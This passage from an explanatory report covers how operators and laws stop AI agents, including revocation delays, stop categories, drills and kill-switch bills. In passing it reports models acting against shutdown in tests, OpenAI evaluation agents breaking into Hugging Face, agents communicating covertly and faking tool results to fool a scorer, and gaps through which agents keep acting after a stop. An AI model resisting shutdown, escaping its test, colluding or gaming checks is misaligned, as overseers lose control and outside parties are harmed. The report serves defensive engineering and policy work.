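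In October, an Australian parliamentary inquiry proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which independent experts would work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare incident. Experts inside a company could notice a warning in May rather than reconstruct it in August, though after a few years they might adopt the company's views.

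Public reviews can lack independence too. Services Australia, the agency that had failed to notice the Medicare intrusion, helped carry out Australia's review of the incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the review was too easy on the agency.

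## Stopping an agent safely

Before deciding how to stop an agent, an operator has to decide how much to stop. For example, a clerk might notice that a retailer's refund agent is sending money to customers who never asked for any. She could have the payment service refuse one refund, or she could cut off the model, which would also stop it from answering product questions on the retailer's website.

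### How much to stop

| What stops | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The payment service refuses one refund | The rest of the case |
| One task | A clerk takes over one customer's case | The agent's other cases |
| One agent | A supervisor cuts the refund agent off from every system | Clerks and other agents |
| One tool for all agents | The payment service refuses refunds from any agent | Clerks' refunds and the agents' other work |
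| A model behind many services | The retailer blocks all calls to the model | Only services that don't use it |

A narrow stop interrupts less work, but it has to cover everything the fault affects. Three wrong refunds might come from three customers using the same trick, or from a new version of the model that affects every case. Until someone knows the cause, the retailer should stop all the agent's payments.

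Cutting off a model is harder to justify because it could disrupt critical services that rely on it, as IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a product that is supposed to stop one agent and leave the others running, but this is the vendor's claim and no test results accompany it.

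Shared components make it harder to stop only one agent. Suppose the refund agent and a recall agent both send mail through the same email agent. Stopping the email agent would delay the recall agent's safety notices, but leaving it running might let the refund agent's unsent messages go out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that a shared worker continue only under permissions that don't come from the stopped agent. The system must also account for everything the worker had already accepted on that agent's behalf.

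### Three ways to stop a machine

Factories have a similar problem with stopping motors and blades. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), better known as IEC 60204-1, is a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The first two columns below follow the summary of its stop categories in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the third gives an equivalent for the refund agent.

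| Category | Machine | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | The payment service rejects the agent's credential and the host computer kills its processes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The harness takes no new cases, settles any payment in progress, then loses its credentials and shuts down |
| 2 | The machine brakes and keeps its power | The harness holds every case, but the agent keeps its memory and credentials |

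Cutting the power doesn't always stop a machine at once. Schneider Electric warns users to keep people out of the area while a machine coasts down. Similarly, payment instructions that have already reached the card network will still go through after an operator stops the refund agent.

A category 1 stop avoids leaving cases half finished, but ordinary code must carry it out within a deadline of perhaps 60 seconds. Some models have acted against shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise calls for controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass.

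A category 2 stop is only a pause. According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*, it is meant for changes of operating mode and may not be used in an emergency. The retailer could pause the agent while an engineer rewords its replies. It shouldn't rely on a pause if someone may have hijacked the agent, because the agent would still have everything it needed to start paying again.

Pausing an agent may not stop all of its actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five could pause a run for a person's approval, but in all five the pause held back only the action awaiting approval. Another action requested in the same step went ahead. With live models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service conversations, models made changes one at a time, so the gap did no harm.

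A risk assessment should determine the stop category, as Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains. For the refund agent, the retailer can combine two categories. The payment service should refuse new refunds immediately, and the harness can run for another minute to save its notes and hand open cases to clerks.

### What each mechanism leaves running

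Yue stopped OpenClaw by killing its processes, which worked because the agent was doing all its work on one machine. But a company's agent may have work in several places. The table draws partly on Zhu and Wang's comparison of what different ways of stopping an agent prove.

| Mechanism | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent's program on one machine | Scheduled jobs, sub-agents and payments already sent |
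| Revoking the credential | The agent's ability to get new access | Access that services don't recheck, and work they have already accepted |
| Closing the network route | Traffic between the agent and a service | Work inside that service, and traffic by other routes |
| Cancelling queued work | Tasks that nobody has started | Tasks that a worker has already picked up |
| Stopping sub-agents and schedules | Delegated and future work | Anything missing from the records |

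A framework can report a run as cancelled while the run is still acting. Khan tested this without a model, using small programs that called a tool and logged the moment it took effect. In each of the six frameworks he tested, he found a set-up in which the tool took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Often the tool was running on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. Time limits had a similar fault in several frameworks. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided it by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it couldn't cancel.

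The service that receives the request therefore needs to reject late work. In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew authority centrally. The action did not take effect in two runs where the receiving service also blocked work under the old authority. Khan's barrier, a program called SoundGate, blocked every late action he had measured, provided that every action passed through it. It added about a millisecond to each change.

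A network block is useful when the agent may control its own machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Nvidia Sentry, which monitors agents from outside the host computer and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine one within milliseconds. But a block also cuts off the harness, so clerks need another way to check whether a payment went through.

Stopping an agent can even set off new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Someone must disable that task first. Lu is writing about test environments, but the same procedure suits the refund agent:

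1. The payment service refuses all requests from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Shutdown software disables scheduled jobs and anything set to start when the agent goes silent.
3. It cancels queued refunds and emails.
4. The host computers end the processes of the agent and its sub-agents.
5. A separate program looks for live processes, pending tasks and credentials that still work.

The shutdown software can find this work only if the harness recorded each job when the agent created it, somewhere the agent can't edit. If the records are incomplete, the retailer may have to stop unrelated work as well. The final check should return "stopped", "still running" or "unknown". Zhu and Wang insist that a timed-out check must never count as a successful stop.

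### Tokens that outlive the stop

Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately. Many services accept self-contained access tokens, which list the holder's permissions and an expiry time and carry the issuer's signature. A service can verify the signature itself, so it doesn't check with the issuer whether the token is still valid. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, acknowledge that revoking such tokens immediately requires an extra exchange between issuer and service, which their standard doesn't define.

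Suppose the refund agent receives a 60-minute token at 15:00 and a supervisor revokes its access at 15:01. The issuer will not give it another token, but the payment service will accept the old one until 16:00.

In widely used login systems, a token can keep working after an administrator revokes access. In Microsoft's Entra ID, an existing token can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Auth0's tokens last 24 hours by default, and deleting the grant stops the holder from getting a new token but doesn't cancel the existing one, according to Auth0's *Revoke Access to APIs Using Application Grants*.

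Microsoft can also notify services when it revokes access. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. In Insinuator's tests, each run only three times, the delay was usually 10 to 40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams and up to five minutes for Exchange. Coverage was a bigger problem than delay. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could read supported the notices, and Microsoft's own programs often requested tokens that didn't use them. Where the notices are used, tokens may last up to 28 hours, which makes them riskier than one-hour tokens if no notice arrives.

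Agents usually have software identities, which get less protection than human accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, continuous access evaluation for these identities covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its cloud data. It also excludes managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud creates and maintains for software. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports a single undated test in which a software identity was deleted but could still be used to send requests to Graph almost a day later. Microsoft may have changed this since.

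Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, though Microsoft found that they made its services less reliable. The retailer has a simpler option because it runs the payment service itself. Before each refund, the service can check whether anyone has stopped the agent. According to Insinuator, Microsoft considers a check on every request too expensive at its scale, but the refund agent would need only about 800 checks a day.

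The retailer should also revoke every credential the agent passed to its sub-agents. If the shutdown is permanent, the retailer should delete the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking an identity's access may leave its registration and its trusted links to other systems in place.

### What sixteen minutes cost

The loss before a stop takes effect is

loss = rate × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time)

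Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $2,000 a minute, in ten refunds of $200. An alert takes ten minutes to reach a supervisor, she takes four to decide, and the shutdown takes two. In those 16 minutes the agent pays out $32,000. The $5,000 hourly limit would halt the payments after two and a half minutes, before anyone knew about the fault.

If the shutdown revokes the credential but the payment service doesn't check for revocation, a fresh 60-minute token extends the total to 76 minutes.

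| When access really ends | No hourly limit | $5,000 in any 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| After 16 minutes | $32,000 | $5,000 |
| After 76 minutes | $152,000 | $10,000 |

If the limit resets on the hour instead, the losses in the last column could reach $10,000 and $15,000. Either way, the limit gives people time to act, but they still have to stop the agent. Until they do, the faulty agent would use up each hour's allowance, leaving nothing for customers with real claims and costing the retailer $5,000 an hour.

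Without the limit, cutting detection time from ten minutes to one would save $18,000, while halving the shutdown time would save $2,000. People have even less time to stop faster systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

### Work left half done

An agent can be stopped between two steps. Suppose it is stopped after paying a customer back $180 for a broken coffee grinder but before marking the order as refunded. The order record still shows that she is owed the money, so a clerk who picks up the case may pay her again.

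*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a remote service doesn't prove that the request had no effect. A payment service may have moved money even if it returned an error, so the clerk should look for the payment in the card network's records before anyone retries it.

A database can undo a half-finished transaction by restoring the old values only if it holds all the data involved, so a retailer's database can't return money to a customer's bank account this way. Engineers handle such cases with a saga, which splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

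| Step | Compensating transaction | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve $180 of the customer's daily limit | Release it | Another refund refused in the meantime |
| Pay $180 | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse |
| Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark | A clerk may have acted on it |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | She has read the first email |

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) identifies two of these weaknesses: other services can see an effect until the compensation runs, and some effects, such as a sent email, are irreversible. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) notes that a reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, if a wrong charge causes a customer's rent payment to bounce, refunding the charge a week later doesn't fully compensate the customer.

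Reversing isn't always right. If the grinder was broken, the retailer should finish the case by marking the order and sending the email. If the claim was false, the retailer should ask for the $180 back and accept that it may not recover the money.

Agents complicate this because they choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write all the compensations for a case in advance. A deployer can instead write one for each tool and use the log to determine their order. Ordinary code should run them, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on model prompts for some recovery operations. The compensations also need their own credential, since the agent's credential no longer works. Only 27 of the 435 works on agents covered by *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back.

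### When stopping does more harm

For payments, stopping the agent is usually safer, because the retailer can pay a late refund tomorrow but may never recover a wrong one. But unhandled cases build up while the agent is stopped. If ten clerks each handle ten cases an hour for eight hours, they can do 800 of the agent's 2,000 daily cases, so the backlog grows by 1,200 a day.

Some agents run services that must continue without interruption. Switching off an agent that controls the cooling in a food warehouse, for example, could ruin the stock. Lu's rule is that a trusted replacement must take over such a service before the agent stops. In the warehouse, the replacement could be an ordinary thermostat set to a fixed temperature. The deployer has to install and test it before the agent goes live, because nobody can build one during an emergency.

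Immediately stopping an agent that is halfway through moving records from one database to another could leave neither copy complete. The move should have checkpoints, so that a controlled stop can let the agent continue only to the next one.

An intervention short of stopping the agent is sometimes enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists six: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing permissions, modifying an action, deferring it and rolling it back. For example, if the refund agent misjudges photographs, the retailer could send claims with photographs to clerks and let the agent keep handling the rest.

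The security company Check Point also argues that a kill switch should be the last resort for an agent that is merely overzealous, the Finnish magazine ETN reports. It prefers to block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative. For an agent under an attacker's control, it too recommends an immediate automatic stop. In Check Point's own experiments, blocking an action and offering an alternative stopped attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as without protection. Check Point sells security products, and the experiments didn't test a commercial one.

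### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software can limit a fault to one minute's losses when a person would need four minutes to decide, provided someone has defined the warning signs in advance. A security executive quoted by IT Brew suggests watching for sudden spikes in requests, unusually large data pulls and repeated refusals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds leaked credentials, detected injections and changes to the model or prompt. Loss of monitoring should also trigger a stop, as Lu recommends for tests, because a broken monitor would otherwise look the same as a period with no warning signs.

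The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. If customers write only during a ten-hour working day, the refund agent normally pays about $800 every ten minutes. A $1,000 trigger would fire several times on an ordinary day, while a $2,000 trigger would rarely fire by chance and would still catch the $2,000-a-minute fault within about a minute. A product recall could still set it off, so the owner should adjust the threshold before approving a batch of oven refunds.

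Even a trigger that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms. A trigger that checks the agent every ten minutes and is wrong 1% of the time would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If real faults occur twice a year, staff would see more than 260 false alarms for each real fault and would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

The response can therefore increase in steps. A weak sign could lower the agent's limits, a stronger one could halt its payments, and a leaked credential could stop it altogether. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a controller that can tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but can never loosen the limits. This prevents an attacker from tricking the controller into loosening them, though a series of false alarms could leave the agent unable to do anything until a person resets it. The paper has no experiments to show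 how often that would happen.

Simple caps on steps or time are still worth having. Marín and Chaudhary cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents got stuck in loops for up to nine days. A cap of 50 steps or ten minutes per case would have ended such a loop without any statistics.

### Who may stop the agent

Every supervisor on shift should be able to stop the refund agent without asking permission, because a mistaken stop does far less harm than a late one. Only the owner should be able to restart it. If the same people had to agree on both decisions, a supervisor might hesitate to stop the agent for fear of being unable to restart it.

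The stop command still needs a staff login. *The Law of Stop* warns that an agent may obey a stop order without checking who sent it. A customer should be able to end her own case by typing "stop", but she shouldn't be able to halt the other 1,999 cases. An attacker might want to halt them, for instance to push fraudulent claims onto overworked clerks. Staff should therefore issue the command from a separate system, with a login that works even when the agent's servers are down.

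IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should stop an agent that is part of purchased software. Both should be able to, since the vendor may learn of a fault first and the customer can judge what a stop would interrupt. They need to agree beforehand how they will notify each other. In some cases, a government may also order a stop.

### Practising the stop

Companies deploy AI systems faster than they update their incident plans, according to Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), he argues that every phase of incident response needs rethinking for attacks on agents.

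A drill is the most direct way to test whether the retailer's plan works. The organiser gives a test copy of the agent its own credential and one of the retailer's cards, then makes it request refunds at an abnormal rate. A supervisor who hasn't been warned receives the alert and has to stop the agent. The organiser times detection, decision and shutdown separately, and takes the end time from the last payment in the card network's records, not from the "agent stopped" message.

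The drill should also include work that a careless stop would miss. The organiser can schedule a $1 refund for 30 minutes after the shutdown, place another in the queue and give a sub-agent its own token. She then monitors payments for at least 60 minutes, the lifetime of the longest-lived token. Any payment in that time counts as a failure, even if the supervisor pressed the button within seconds.

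Some drills should take place at night or while the usual engineer is away. Others should be false alarms, so that staff practise checking the evidence and handing cases back. The retailer should repeat the drill after any change to its credentials, queues or sub-agents, because each change can create a new way for work to continue after a stop.

### Conditions for restart

A stopped agent shouldn't resume just because the alarm has stopped. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations in July 2026 without knowing that agents had been communicating, and the agents soon set up a new message board. Before restarting the agent, the retailer's owner should know what caused the wrong refunds and have a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

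Lu recommends checking the configuration before a restart and reviewing any saved state that the agent will reuse. A false instruction in the agent's notes could cause the same fault again, even in a clean copy of the program. The agent should receive new credentials, and the old ones should stay revoked.

Resuming an unfinished case can also pay a customer twice. When LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, resumes after a pause for approval, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, including any payment that step had already made. Khan found no repeated steps in three other frameworks, which keep a record of completed work. With any framework, the retailer can guard against double payment by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service refuse to pay the same number twice.

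Access may also return to some tools before others. Microsoft warns that after an administrator re-enables a user's account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. An agent that resumed during this delay might pay refunds but be unable to email the customers. Someone should confirm that every tool works before the agent takes a case.

The refund agent can then resume serving 5% of customers with a $1,000 hourly limit, as in its first limited release. If nobody has found the cause of the fault, the agent can still draft refunds without a payment credential, and clerks can check and pay them.

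## Legal duties and powers to stop an AI system

So far, the retailer has built ways to stop its refund agent voluntarily. A law can require a company to be able to stop its system, or let a public authority order the system stopped. A company that is only required to have a working switch can still decide not to use it.

### Europe's duty to have a stop button

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

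The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching one, and it requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight. OpenClaw's list of exact stop phrases might have counted as a "similar procedure", even though Yue couldn't make it work.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't oblige its provider to include a stop button. Even for high-risk systems, the duty hasn't started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market by the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

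### What European authorities can order

The power to order a stop belongs mainly to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety. Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. If another member state or the European Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

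This power extends beyond high-risk systems. A refund agent might qualify as a danger to people's rights if it refused refunds to people with foreign names, but would hardly qualify if it overpaid customers.

An authority that wants to stop a running agent needs a recall, which can include disabling copies already in use. Withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind a retailer rents to run an agent, to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

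These procedures suit cases where an authority needs evidence and the harm builds up over months, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates against women, but they are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is currently breaking into someone's servers.

### The American kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a US House bill for emergencies that combines a duty with a power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency.

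The bill covers a company that operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices, or a product built on such a system. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The retailer falls far short of these thresholds, but its provider may meet them. The bill could also cover a large software company that builds agents on someone else's model.

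Because the threshold is tied to cloud prices, a model could lose its covered status when prices fall. If a model needed $120 million of computing power and prices then fell by 20%, the same computing power would cost $96 million, which is below the threshold. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions each year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

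The department must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version, but it could decide not to require them. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rule.

Under a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower than that because the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. It is also much broader, because most of the incidents it lists don't require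 any harm. One is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, that could include an agent that deletes someone's email against her instructions.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data. It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department then verifies its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

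Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than stopping. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which may be the more serious threat.

As of 5 October, the legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed 11 cosponsors for the bill, nine of them Democrats, and no roll-call votes.

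### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the two events together. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the breach probably did not shape the bill's wording, though it may explain its timing and the attention it got.

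The bill's wording fits the breach badly. The bill excludes events that happen during red-teaming (simulated attacks on an AI system) or other structured testing from its covered incidents, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation. Without that exclusion, the breach would probably have met at least one of the bill's four definitions.

| Covered incident | Minimum harm | Did the breach fit, apart from the testing exclusion? |
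|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | None | Doubtful |
| Unintended conduct that causes serious harm | 10 deaths or $100 million | Probably not |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | Arguably, because some agents faked tool results to fool a scorer |
| Loss of control | None | Very likely |

A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since Article 2(8) excludes most testing before a system or model goes on the market.

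The bill is also unclear about unreleased models. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI is presumably a covered company because it sells access to some of its models. The bill could then cover every model OpenAI has built above the $100 million threshold, or only those it offers to others. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that built a dangerous model but sold nothing.

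Even a law that clearly applied might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could already stop its evaluations but misjudged the alert of 27 June. If that alert had started the 15-day reporting period, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the three-day break-in. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, so an order based on that discovery would have come a week too late.

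The reporting duty might still have helped, because a company that has to explain an alert to a government department may investigate it more carefully. But the duty would have to cover incidents in testing.

### The Senate proposal

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but would leave its use to them rather than the government.

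On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action. Kennedy's request failed without a vote on the bill, so the outcome is weak evidence of how much support the bill has.

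Paul's worry about doctors applies much less to the House bill, because its revenue threshold would exclude almost every medical practice and most software makers. But a prescription service that runs on a covered company's model would still stop working if the model were stopped.

### The British amendment

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a public power as an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The clause appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (21 August 2026). In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an earlier version, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

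The Lords' clause has a much higher threshold than the American bill, but it also covers more than AI companies.

| | H.R. 9917 | Lords amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | A covered company's AI system | An AI system in wide use, or a data centre |
| When | After a covered incident | When AI has helped compromise important networks and this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps towards a debate in each House |
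| Emergency drills | Not mentioned | Regular exercises |
| Restart | No conditions | After an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |
| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison |

Under the British clause, the prison sentence is for failing to prepare for a shutdown order or to follow the restart rules, and the clause doesn't clearly make it a crime to disobey the order itself. The clause also lets the High Court cancel enforcement measures and award compensation, but a cross-reference in that part points to the wrong subsection.

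Kidron separately proposed requiring proof, before some AI products are released, that they cannot evade human oversight or shutdown, but no practical amount of testing could prove this.

The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports its statement that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies were responsible for developing safe products, though officials said they were exploring whether further targeted measures might be necessary.

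That statement did not defeat the proposal in Parliament, because the Lords don't vote in Grand Committee and members can bring an idea back at a later stage. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page shows committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. The proposal would follow Clause 29, and the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, from 4 September, starts at Clause 37, so the committee had evidently moved past it. Without the government's support, the proposal is unlikely to become law.

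### Arguments about a government power

Supporters of a government power to shut down AI systems want a last resort for when a company can't or won't stop a dangerous one. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes Clement-Jones calling the power a "vital safety net" that is democratically accountable. A company also has reasons to delay that a government doesn't, because it loses revenue while its model is off and may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from a runaway system would fall on other people.

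Critics reply that an emergency order would usually come too late. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that they point to some attacks by AI agents that took months to detect and were largely over by then. This is a strong objection to relying on the power, but the power may still be worth having because some emergencies last for weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly told British politicians that having off switches is better than having none, but that they should concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that slow AI development.

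Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the House bill than to stop an intrusion with it. The bill's text gives some support to this fear, because an order can be based on a harmless loss of control. An administration could probably find a pretext against a company it disliked, and the company would have to obey while the department reviewed its own decision. Congress could let an order take effect at once, since waiting for a judge would be too slow in an emergency, but have it lapse after, say, seven days unless a court renewed it. Congress could also copy the British provision on compensation.

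A shutdown could do more damage than the incident. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running when they depend on a model. If an order switched off the refund agent's model, the retailer would face a growing backlog. The consequences might be much worse for a hospital or a power company, and security teams could lose a tool they were using to fight the attack.

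The House bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, but not when it issues an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the harm that stopping a system could cause. This omission seems easy to fix. The British power over whole data centres is harder to defend, because one centre may serve many customers who have nothing to do with the AI system. Whatever the law requires, the retailer should test its agent on a second provider's model, so it has a fallback if the first model becomes unavailable.

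Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop trying to do better. A company could install a switch, pass an inspection and still fail to notice when to use it, as OpenAI did in June. But companies can exceed a minimum standard, and the risk of complacency depends partly on what the standard tests. Regular drills, as in the British clause, would reveal more than certifying that the switch exists.

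None of these laws can stop every copy of a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't shut it down. Under the House bill, the government could order a covered company to stop hosting a copy, but it couldn't stop one running on a criminal's own computers. The bill directs the department to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but new definitions wouldn't remove copies people already have. The British power over data centres could be used to stop an open model in any large British facility, whoever developed the model, but the operator could move it abroad.

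Britain would also struggle to stop closed models that run overseas. It can block access to them at home, but this would harm its own firms and the models would keep running. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* includes the related argument that British firms should rely less on foreign technology, though a domestic supplier would benefit from that advice. The United States hosts many of the data centres that run advanced models, so an American power to stop them would reach much further than a British one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can be sure of stopping it.

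## How algorithmic trading is controlled

European firms that trade by algorithm must already be able to cancel all their open orders at once, while the kill switch bills for AI models are still proposals. The firms must also test their programs, limit what the programs can send to an exchange, monitor them as they run and review the controls every year. These duties come from a 2017 EU regulation that traders call RTS 6. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives the British text.

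ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how it interprets the rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing isn't binding, but it answers some questions that also arise with AI agents, including whether a person's approval can replace the other controls. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing. According to ESMA, it still counts if a trader has to approve every order before it goes out, so the firm needs the limits as well as the trader's approval.

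### Testing before use and after a change

Under RTS 6, someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must test the algorithm on systems separate from live trading and check that it sends and receives data correctly when connected to the exchange. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must limit how many securities it can trade, how many exchanges it can use, how large a position it can build, and the price, value and number of its orders.

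An algorithm needs new tests after a material change. ESMA counts as material any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data supplier and changing the logic of the kill switch. The firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it.

ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tests. This could happen at the retailer if its engineers reword the refund agent's instructions twenty times and compare each version only with the previous one. They should compare each version with the last one that passed the full set of tests.

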